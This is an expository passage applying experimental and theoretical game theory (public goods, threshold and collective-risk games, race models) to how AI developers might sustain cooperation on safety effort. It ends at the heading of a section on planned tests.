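32 / (1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 32 ≥ 44 − 24δ, so δ must be at least one half. This matches Reuben and Suetens' general condition, δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − D).

δ can also include impatience. If a company has a 90 percent chance of still facing the same rival next year, and values next year's profit at 80 percent of this year's, its δ is 0.72. Slow detection makes the condition stricter. A defector whose partner notices only after k rounds collects 44 in each of them, so cooperation requires

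δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − D)

In the example, δ must then be at least 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when companies discover a rival's broken promise sooner, even if the penalty stays the same.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee cooperation, because a player may doubt that her partner will cooperate. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to follow the strategy above or to defect every time. If she starts by cooperating, she risks getting 8 in the first round. For the strategy above to match always defecting in expected earnings, δ must now be at least two thirds, so she needs to expect at least three rounds on average instead of two.

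*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many experiments of this kind. Subjects cooperated more when a selfish player could gain from it in the long run. But cooperation reached high levels only when it also made sense for players who seriously doubted that their partners would cooperate. Most subjects used simple strategies, such as always defecting, copying the partner's last choice, or cooperating until the first defection.

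Between two players, withdrawing cooperation may work better than paying to punish. In an experiment with 104 subjects at Harvard, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could cooperate, defect or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but did not raise average earnings, and the players who earned the most rarely used it.

In larger groups, a player who withdraws her contribution hurts the free rider but also the other contributors, who may then cut their own contributions. Costly punishment is useful in such groups because players can aim it at one person. An AI developer with a single close rival could therefore rely on withdrawal more safely than a developer in a group of five or six of similar strength.

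### Talking and voting

Communication helps a good deal, even in games with a known last round, where it should not matter to selfish players because a promise does not change what anyone earns by breaking it. Andrighetto and colleagues found that players contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate against punishers. When the researchers compared their results with earlier experiments, they did not find that retaliation lowered cooperation. Their players had fixed labels, so everyone could track who had done what, which may be one reason the players avoided the feuds that Nikiforakis observed.

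Groups can also replace private punishment with a rule. In the 20-token game, a player gains 0.6 by keeping a token, so a fine of more than 0.6 per token kept makes full contribution the best selfish choice. If everyone then contributes, nobody pays the fine, and the group loses only the cost of running the scheme. When experimenters let groups vote on what to fine and how heavily, most groups soon chose a fine that made contributing worthwhile.

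Voting can also prevent antisocial punishment. In a 2009 experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman, groups voted on whom their members could punish. Most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, but none allowed punishment of high contributors. A shared rule also spares individuals the danger of confronting a free rider themselves, which is one of John Locke's arguments for leaving punishment to the state.

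These votes were easy in one respect, because all the players had the same number of tokens and gained equally from the pot. AI companies differ in size, funding and position in the race, so the others may see a rule that suits the leader as a way to keep them behind. Competition law may also limit what companies can agree about release dates or spending.

### Where cooperation lasts without punishment

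Without punishment, contributions usually fall when several anonymous players with mixed attitudes play a linear game for a known number of rounds and cannot talk. Most of the experiments used to support the claim that cooperation always decays without punishment have this design, so the claim is too broad.

The most cooperative of Gächter and Thöni's sorted groups kept contributions high to the end without the threat of punishment. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a high chance of another round, subjects often cooperate more as they gain experience. Punishment doesn't guarantee high contributions, as the least cooperative cities in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment show.

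AI developers know one another by name, have no agreed last round and can speak in public, all of which favour cooperation. But they cannot see one another's effort clearly, and they did not choose one another for willingness to cooperate.

### What companies and states have in place of fines

The closest commercial equivalent of peer punishment is customers leaving a careless developer, since they bear a cost when they switch suppliers. But customers respond mainly to what the product does for them. They may leave because a chatbot gives wrong answers, yet have no way to notice that its maker skipped research on preventing a catastrophe. They may also leave a developer that delays a release for safety testing. This hurts a contributor, as antisocial punishment does, although the customers mean no harm.

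Researchers who resign or refuse a job can seriously harm a developer that depends on a small pool of specialists. Current employees also know more about the developer's safety effort than any customer does. But in the experiments, tokens lost to punishment disappear, whereas a researcher who leaves one company usually joins another. Rivals therefore have a selfish reason to encourage departures, whether or not the company deserves to be punished.

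Regulation is the closest equivalent to the formal fines that groups vote for in experiments. Regulators can penalise a company without any rival having to pay for it or risk retaliation, and they can demand records that competitors never see. But a regulator usually covers one jurisdiction, acts slowly and has to defend its decisions in court. It also has to define what counts as enough safety effort before it can penalise a company, whereas a laboratory fine follows automatically from an exact number.

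States can restrict exports of advanced chips to a rival country. This costs the restricting state money, as punishing did in the laboratory, because its companies lose sales. But governments generally impose such controls to preserve a military or economic advantage, and a developer in the rival country can't escape them by doing more safety testing. Fehr and Gächter's free riders could avoid punishment by contributing more, which is how punishment raised contributions. Export controls could work the same way only if the restricting state offered to relax them in return for safety effort it could verify. The rival can also retaliate with its own restrictions.

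## What changes when a group must reach a threshold to avoid a loss?

In a threshold game, even a selfish player can gain by contributing, but only if enough others contribute too, so success depends heavily on what players expect of one another. Laboratory groups mostly reach the target when they know exactly what it is and can announce their plans first. When they know only that it falls within a wide range, they nearly always miss it. AI developers have less information than these groups, because nobody knows how much safety effort is enough. For some dangers, the total effort may not matter, since one careless developer could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone.

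### Two stable outcomes

In a threshold game, a group gets a benefit, or avoids a loss, only if total contributions reach a set amount. In *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, Marks and Croson (1998) gave each of five players 55 tokens worth 1 cent apiece. If the group contributed at least 125 tokens, every player received 50 cents.

Suppose players lose their contributions if the group falls short. If nobody else gives anything, a single player can't reach 125 with her 55 tokens, so she should keep them. But if the other four have given 25 each, she can complete the target by adding 25, and she gets 50 cents for it. If she gave only 24 she would lose them all, and any tokens she gave beyond 25 would be wasted. So there are two kinds of Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. In one kind nobody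 gives, and in the other the group gives exactly 125.

The group can also divide the 125-token contribution in many ways. Three players could give 40 each and a fourth could give 5, and all would still gain. Players may agree that the target is worth reaching but disagree about who should contribute how much.

A player who considers giving her equal share has to ask how likely the others are to supply the rest. Giving pays if

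chance that the others supply the rest ≥ T / (n × v)

where T is the target, n the number of players and v what success is worth to each. Here the limit is 125 / 250, or one half. If each of the other four is equally likely to give a full share, and they decide independently, each must be at least 84 percent likely to do so. In a group of ten with the same ratio of benefit to cost, the figure is 93 percent.

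In a threshold game, even a selfish player has to consider what the others will give, so matching their contributions is weaker evidence of a wish to be fair than it is in the linear game.

### Larger benefits, refunds and rebates

The step return is the ratio of the group's total benefit to the target, n × v / T. In 2000, Croson and Marks pooled earlier threshold experiments and ran new ones with low, medium and high step returns. Players gave more when the step return was higher, as they do in the linear game when each token pays back more. This fits the formula above, by which a player needs a 50 percent chance of success when the step return is 2 but only 25 percent when it is 4.

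Refunds reduce the risk of losing a contribution when the group misses its target. Niagara Mohawk, a New York power company, asked customers to pay a fixed monthly fee towards a renewable energy project and promised to return the money if too few signed up. Players in Marks and Croson's experiment also got their tokens back when their group missed the target.

*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that refunds generally raised contributions in earlier laboratory experiments, though not always significantly. List and Lucking-Reiley then tested refunds by writing to 3,000 Florida households, asking each of six groups of 500 to help buy a separate $3,000 computer for a university research centre. The letters said the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 percent of the price, and half the letters promised a refund if the appeal fell short.

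| Share already raised | Still needed | Given without refund | Given with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Refunds raised donations by 21 percent overall, while increasing the seed money from 10 to 67 percent of the target raised them more than fivefold. Only the two appeals with the most seed money reached their targets. Donors may have given more because success looked likely, or because they took the seed money as a sign that the project was good.

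A developer that delays a training run can't recover the lost time, but it can promise to delay only if certain rivals do the same, which protects it much as a refund would.

Marks and Croson compared three rebate rules for contributions above the target: discarding the excess, returning it in proportion to what each player had given, and spending it on a further benefit for the group. Groups landed exactly on the target more often when the excess was discarded, and gave the most when it funded a further benefit. Extra safety effort is more like the last case, since testing beyond the minimum can still lower risk. For safety, whether a group falls short of its target therefore matters more than whether it hits the target exactly.

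### Three levels of risk

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) turned the threshold game into one about avoiding a loss. Thirty groups of six students played ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group collected €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group. The target money was to pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

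A fair share is €20, or €2 per round, which leaves each player with €20 if everyone gives it. If nobody gives anything, a player keeps €40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of the loss. Giving a fair share therefore beats a group in which nobody gives when

20 > 40 × (1 − p)

so p must be above one half.

| Probability of loss | Kept if all give €20 | Expected if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
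|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk of loss, the groups had no financial reason to reach the target, so their failure is not surprising. At 50 percent, players would end up with the same amount on average whether or not the group reached the target, although a cautious player should prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing. The failures at 90 percent are the most worrying, because success would have left each player with five times as much on average.

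Pessimism alone doesn't explain those failures well. In a simplified version where each player decides once, a player might expect the others either to give €100 in total or to fall too far short for her to make up the difference. She should then give €20 if she thinks they are at least 11 percent likely to give the €100. But she may also hope that the others will give more than their share, so that she can give less.

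Suppose the others have given their final amounts and the group is still short of the threshold. A selfish player who has not yet given anything should cover the shortfall if it is no larger than 40 × p, which is €36 at 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 10 percent. At 90 percent, her best choice depends on the others' total as follows.

| Others' total | Her best contribution |
|---|---|
| €70 | €0 |
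| €84 | €36 |
| €100 | €20 |
| €120 | €0 |

When others give more, a player may start contributing, but once the target is within reach, she can give less. Four players could give €30 each while the other two gave nothing, and no player would gain by changing her contribution. A developer that sees a rival do more safety work might likewise do more or less itself, without any change in its attitude to the rival.

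Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) studied the game in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, using a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread. Not contributing was the only equilibrium when the risk of loss was low, while high risk favoured contributing. At intermediate risk, groups did better when they could contribute over several rounds, because players could respond to one another.

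### Unequal wealth and non-binding pledges

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) used the same target, with a 50 percent probability of loss if a group missed it. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed €2 from each player per round. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 per round from each of three players and nothing from the other three. All groups had €36 in the pot when players began choosing for themselves, but unequal groups had three "rich" players with €40 left and three "poor" players with €28. In half the groups, players twice announced non-binding plans for how much they would give.

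| Groups | Reached the target without pledges | Reached it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In both comparisons, groups succeeded more often with pledges. In total, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with them and 7 of 20 without. Each condition had only ten groups, so chance could explain much of the difference. The apparent harm from inequality is even less certain.

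Even the equal groups without pledges did better than the groups in Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues' experiment, where only one in ten succeeded at the same risk. One likely reason is that the equal groups already had money in the pot. Each player had €34 left and would keep €20 if everyone finished their shares, compared with an average of €17 if everyone stopped giving. At the start of the original game, the two options had the same average payoff.

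In unequal groups, if everyone gave equally from then on, a rich player would end up with €26, compared with an average of €20 if everyone stopped giving. A poor player would get €14 either way. The poor therefore gained on average only if the rich gave more than the poor did.

In successful unequal groups, rich and poor players each contributed about €20 over the game. In groups that failed, rich players contributed €12.83 each and poor players €18.17, including what the computer had given for them. Rich players in successful groups also gave more in the first free round, €3.17 compared with €2.06. Early giving counts towards the target, so some link with success is automatic, but an extra €1 or so from each of three rich players is far less than the €27 by which failing groups fell short on average. Tavoni and colleagues think the early giving mattered mainly as a signal.

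Players' views of fairness also tended to favor themselves. Ninety percent of the poor, but only 62 percent of the rich, thought the rich should contribute more during the free rounds. A similar disagreement may arise if a leading AI company asks smaller rivals to accept the same delay as it does. The leader may think an equal delay is fair, while the rivals think the leader can bear a longer one.

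Most players roughly kept their promises. In the second pledge, equal groups promised an average of €29.6 for the last three rounds and gave €30.0, while unequal groups promised €32.6 and gave €31.8. Other forms of communication can help too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could share their feelings and expectations did better. Cooperative players tolerated a growing shortfall for longer, but genuine free riders did not change their behaviour.

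### Not knowing where the threshold lies

Cooperation can collapse when a group doesn't know how much effort would prevent a loss, but uncertainty about how bad the loss would be does little harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately in an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*.

Each player could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. In the basic condition, everyone lost €15 unless the group contributed 150 chips, which required expensive chips as well as cheap ones. Players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount before contributing, but neither was binding.

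With a known target, an equal share is 15 chips. If all the others give their shares, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 she forgoes, but causes a €15 loss. She should therefore give the chip.

Suppose the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Above 100, each chip reduces the probability of the loss by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. An expensive chip costs its giver €1 and, with the €0.05 return, brings her €0.20. It brings the whole group €2, so the group does best by giving 200 chips, but each player gains by keeping her expensive ones. The uncertain target therefore makes the game something like the linear public goods game again.

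| What players knew | Average pledge per player | Average given by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and size of loss | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Target, but loss of €10 to €20 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss, but target of 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Only a range for each | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Pledges were reliable only when players knew the target. When they didn't know it, they pledged slightly more than when they did, but gave about half as much. Most gave less than they had pledged, including 82 percent of players when only the target was uncertain. With a known target, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, and the two failures each happened because a single player broke a pledge.

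Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), had argued that a threshold can enforce an agreement if each country would lose more from missing it than it would save by free riding. The experiment supports this, but only when players know where the threshold is.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated where cooperation should collapse. If the target could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one extra chip within that range lowers the probability of the loss by 1/R. When everyone else is doing enough to guarantee safety, a player should do her part if

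X / R ≥ c − b

where X is the loss, c the cost of an expensive chip and b what the chip pays back to its giver. With X = €15, c = €1 and b = €0.05, R must be no more than 15.8. The theory thus predicts success for a range of 145 to 155 and failure for 140 to 160, although the average target is 150 in both.

| Possible targets | Width of range | What the ten groups achieved | Players who kept their pledges |
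|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, the rest had a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | One reduced the risk by 7 points | 18% |

Outcomes changed abruptly when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the theory predicted, while promise-keeping declined more gradually. The results for a threshold of 150 and for a range of 100 to 200 are identical to those from 2012 and appear to come from the same sessions, so they don't count as a replication. The results for the three ranges in between are new evidence.

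Research that narrows the uncertainty may therefore do little to increase cooperation until the uncertainty falls below the dividing line. Players who knew that the target was between 140 and 160 failed to avoid the loss, as did those who knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

The experimenters also told players how likely each value was. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, points out that earlier work had treated uncertainty as known odds in this way. Cooperation suffered particularly badly when the researchers withheld the odds too. Groups coped better when members showed early on that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

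### Pledge and review

The Paris Agreement relies on countries announcing their own climate plans and reviewing one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a similar process with 195 students in groups of five. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the probability of the loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips, the most a group could give. As in the game with a range of 100 to 200, contributing expensive chips was good for the group but bad for the individual.

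Players chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. In three of the four conditions, they also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either before contributing, between the stages or after the last stage. The grades did not affect earnings.

Grading made players' statements more ambitious but had little effect on their contributions. Grading at the end worked best, raising contributions by 19 percent and reducing the average probability of loss from 84 to 62 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant on the main test (p = 0.112). The other two kinds of review had no clear effect on contributions.

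Players gave final grades after all contributions had been made, so any benefit must have come from players expecting them. This is plausible, since only the final grades could cover all of a player's contributions. When players graded before contributing, they rewarded high pledges because they had nothing else to judge. At the end, they gave worse grades to players who had pledged more than others but contributed the same.

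Free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg classed anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 groups that reached 75 chips had an average of 0.09 free riders, compared with 1.66 in the six groups that gave 50 or fewer. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a free rider leaves more for the others to supply. But conditional cooperators also cut their second-stage contributions after seeing free riders, which increased the shortfall.

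A bargaining version of pledge and review has worked better, increasing efficiency in every setting tested, including those without uncertainty. The experimenters suggest that it let conditional cooperators test their partners without risk. How much a pledge helps may therefore depend on whether those who make it are protected if others refuse to do their part.

### Not knowing how much time is left

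A group may know how much it must raise but not by when. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated the 90 percent version of the €120 game with students in Brussels, without mentioning climate change. Some groups knew the game would last ten rounds, while others knew only that ten was the average. Under low uncertainty, the game had a one in three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. Under high uncertainty, the chance was one in five, starting after round 6.

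A group that gives €12 per round reaches the target in exactly ten rounds, so it risks missing the target when the end is uncertain. The game has a 56 percent chance of stopping before round 10 under low uncertainty and a 59 percent chance under high uncertainty. To be safe, a group has to average €15 per round to reach the target by round 8 under low uncertainty, or €20 per round to reach it by round 6 under high uncertainty.

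Players gave earlier when they didn't know exactly when the game would end. Eight of the 12 groups that knew when it would end reached the threshold, and groups under low uncertainty did about as well. Fewer groups succeeded under high uncertainty, even though their players gave still more in the early rounds. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players hesitated to make even larger early contributions when they couldn't be sure that others would do the same.

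Uncertain timing also made reciprocity more visible. When players knew when the game would end, their contributions did not depend significantly on what the rest of the group had given in the previous round. When the end was uncertain, players in successful groups gave more after the others had given more. Uncertainty also made total contributions less equal, with more players giving either more or less than €20.

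This is some evidence that reciprocity helps when a deadline is unknown, but it doesn't show that reciprocity caused the success. The researchers sorted groups by outcome first, and a group whose members start generously may both succeed and look reciprocal. In their model, reciprocal strategies became more common when timing was uncertain, which offers some support.

### When nobody knows how much safety effort is enough

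AI developers don't know how much testing, security or research on control would prevent a catastrophe, or when they will build a system that makes it necessary. They also have no agreed odds, so their position is closer to the ambiguous thresholds that Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues studied than to a threshold drawn at random from a known range. On this evidence, pledges to work towards an unspecified level of safety are a poor guide to what companies will do.

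The size of the possible loss could change this conclusion. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, players facing a range of 100 chips would have had a selfish reason to cooperate if the loss had been at least €95 instead of €15. The harm from an AI catastrophe could far outweigh the effort needed to make one less likely. But a company's own loss may be much smaller than society's, and executives who think a catastrophe very unlikely will discount it further. Even a large enough loss would only make full cooperation stable, and companies could still settle into doing nothing if each expected the others to do the same.

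One response is to replace the unknown threshold with one that people choose. For example, companies could agree not to release a model until it passes specified tests. This gives everyone a clear target, but the tests may be too weak to prevent the danger, and a company that fails them faces no penalty unless somebody imposes one.

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest two ways to create such consequences in climate policy. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so countries gain from joining once enough others have joined. Technology standards can work similarly if they become more useful as more countries adopt them, as happened with rules to limit oil releases from tankers. For AI, large customers or governments could refuse to buy models that fail an agreed test. Companies would then have a commercial reason to pass the test,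 even if nobody knew how much safety was enough.

### The total and the weakest contributor

All the experiments above add contributions together, so one player can make up for another. Some safety work is like this, such as published research that any company can use. But a company can't make up for a rival's poor security by securing its own models twice as well, because everyone is exposed if thieves steal a dangerous model from the rival.

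In the extreme case, safety depends only on the lowest contribution. If four developers make an effort of 10 and a fifth makes an effort of 2, the total is 42 but the level of protection is 2. A selfish developer then has no reason to exceed the lowest effort among the others, but will match it if each unit of protection is worth the effort. Any common level of effort can therefore be stable. A high level is harder to sustain with more rivals. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 81 percent with two rivals and 39 percent with nine.

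Gan's model of competing AI companies is less extreme. A catastrophe can start at any company, but each company's caution still lowers the overall risk. If the companies' risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

where rᵢ is the chance that company i causes one. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Risk at each of five developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
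|---|---|
| 2% at all five | 9.6% |
| 1% at four, 2% at the fifth | 5.9% |
| 1% at four, 10% at the fifth | 13.5% |

If four of five developers halve their risk and the fifth stays as it was, everyone is much safer. But if the fifth takes advantage of their caution and becomes much more reckless, everyone ends up in more danger than before. The industry's average effort could therefore improve while the risk increases. Helping the least careful developer, or holding it to a minimum standard, may then be more useful than persuading the most careful one to do even more.

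Under the formula, a selfish developer also has a small reason to match careful rivals, because its own caution lowers the overall risk more when they are less likely to cause a catastrophe. If the other four developers each have a risk of 2 percent, a developer that cuts its own risk from 2 to 1 percent lowers the overall risk by 0.92 percentage points. If the others have reduced theirs to 1 percent, the same cut lowers it by 0.96 points. The difference of 0.04 points is unlikely to outweigh much commercial pressure to move faster.

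## What happens when players also compete to finish first?

When players also compete for a prize, one player's caution gives the other a chance to get ahead. Models of technology races mostly predict that close rivals will respond to caution with caution, but a trailing company may speed up when the leader slows down. In a 2026 experiment framed as a race between companies, players chose the risky option more often after their rival had chosen it. This response looks too weak to make holding back worthwhile, and the experimenters did not test whether it depends on seeing what the rival does.

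### Matching a cautious rival or overtaking it

Two companies' safety efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one makes it worthwhile for the other to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes it worthwhile for the other to do less. Contributions in the linear public goods game are neither, because a selfish player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others give.

Safety efforts are complements if a player who cares only about her own earnings would respond to more effort from others by increasing her own, and substitutes if she would respond by reducing it. Matching an increase in others' effort is therefore better evidence of a wish to reciprocate when efforts are substitutes than when they are complements.

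A prize can produce either kind of reply, as a simple contest illustrates. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100 and each chooses how fast to go. Every unit of speed costs 1, in money or in added risk, and a company's chance of winning is its share of the two speeds combined. If the rival's speed is b, the best reply is

10 × √b − b

| Rival's speed | Best reply | Chance of winning |
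|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 36 | 24 | 40% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 16 | 24 | 60% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |

When a fast leader slows from 64 to 36, the company behind speeds up from 16 to 24 because it now has a realistic chance of winning. When a slow rival drops from 16 to 4, the company in front can slow down too, from 24 to 16. If two companies are equally fast, a modest slowdown by one hardly changes the other's best speed. A pause by the industry leader may therefore encourage others to overtake it, while the same pause by a company further back encourages the leader to slow down.

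Caution can also become a substitute when companies learn from one another's risks. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make companies deploy AI too early, but that they may instead wait to learn from a rival's experiments without paying for them. If others become more cautious, a company that was waiting for them to test the market loses that option and may decide to go first.

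### How the assumptions change the answer

Copying a rival's behaviour works poorly when the race is short. In the model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, two developers compete for a large prize over a number of rounds. A developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. If the race is short, the prize B matters far more than income along the way. Two safe developers then get B/2 each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner, so the model values their shares s times as highly, but they keep them only with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety is better for both when

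p > 1 − 1/s

Whether developers end up there is a separate matter. Han and colleagues assume that developers imitate whoever earns more, which favours the strategy that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. A safe developer earns B/2 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p) × s × B against a safe one and half as much against an unsafe one. Safety spreads only if

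p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are risks of 33 and 78 percent. Between them, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe development takes over. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is the better outcome in the model, which counts only the developers' gains and losses. If a setback also harmed the public, mutual safety would be worthwhile at lower risks.

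Han and colleagues also included developers that start safe and then copy their rival. In short races, these developers made no difference to the conditions for safety. A copier that meets an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so its retaliation does not stop the rival from winning the prize. In long races, where income in each round matters more than the final prize, the threat of copying did limit unsafe development. Reciprocal strategies in repeated games usually work this way, and they depend on the loser of one round still having something to gain in later rounds.

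The distance between rivals also matters. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. Each unit of safety reduces the state's performance in the race by one unit. A disaster is equally bad for both states.

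In the version where the better performer always wins, the leading state can afford

leader's safety = gap in capability + laggard's safety

because anything more would hand the race to the laggard. The laggard, for its part, has no reason to win with a technology so unsafe that it would do better to let the leader succeed. Suppose losing to a successful rival is worth half as much as winning. The laggard then chooses half the leader's safety level. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. With a gap of 0.1, both figures halve, and with no gap at all, both states abandon safety altogether.

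In this model the states' safety efforts are complements, since each unit of safety the laggard adds lets the leader add one more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, for the same reason, a state that cares a lot about disasters will still cut its own safety when it races against one that cares less.

A third model reaches a similar conclusion for companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, a company that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A promise that competitors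 doubt would not have this effect.

In this model, when more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found the opposite in an earlier model, where extra competitors made everyone less reckless and the most reckless player determined which levels of activity were stable. Predictions about how a larger industry would behave therefore depend heavily on the model's details.

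Companies may fail to stop even when they all want to. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, with each holding out in the hope that another will give in first.

### The race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into a race much like the one in Han and colleagues' model. They recruited participants online and paired them. Each participant represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players also earned a small amount each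 round.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.

Unsafe development carried a risk that depended on how often a player had used it:

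risk of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who won or tied lost all her earnings from the race, including the prize, if she suffered a setback. A player who lost the race kept her small earnings from the rounds and faced no risk.

After each round, players saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 participants. Most of the others timed out or failed a test on the rules.

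### What players stood to earn

Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, 59 in total. If both always choose Unsafe, they each earn 18 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, but keep these 68 units only if they avoid a setback. The table gives expected earnings for these and some other combinations.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
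|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

The supplement to the experiment gives the same 59 units when both players choose Safe and the same formula, 68 × (1 − maximum risk), when both choose Unsafe. The two payoffs are equal at a maximum risk of about 13 percent. In the 10 percent groups, a pair therefore did slightly better if both chose Unsafe than if both chose Safe, so a player who chose Unsafe was not letting the other down the way a free rider does.

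A selfish opponent can easily exploit safe play. A player who plays Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Because the risk depends on the share of Unsafe rounds, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even when that maximum is 90 percent, she faces a 10 percent risk and expects to earn 99.4 units, far more than the 59 from mutual safety.

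When a player takes an Unsafe step, her rival can catch up by copying her in the next round, but only if there is one. From the fifth round on, any Unsafe step has a one in five chance of being the last move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the 20-token game, defecting in the final round raises a player's payoff for that round from 32 to 44. In the race, the last step can double her share of the prize from 50 units to 100.

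In the last row of the table, where the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does better by falling behind on purpose. Losers keep their 16.6 units, while players who tie can expect only 6.8 and winners 11.8. Someone racing to build a dangerous AI system could not protect herself this way, because a catastrophe caused by the winner would harm the loser too.

### The planned tests

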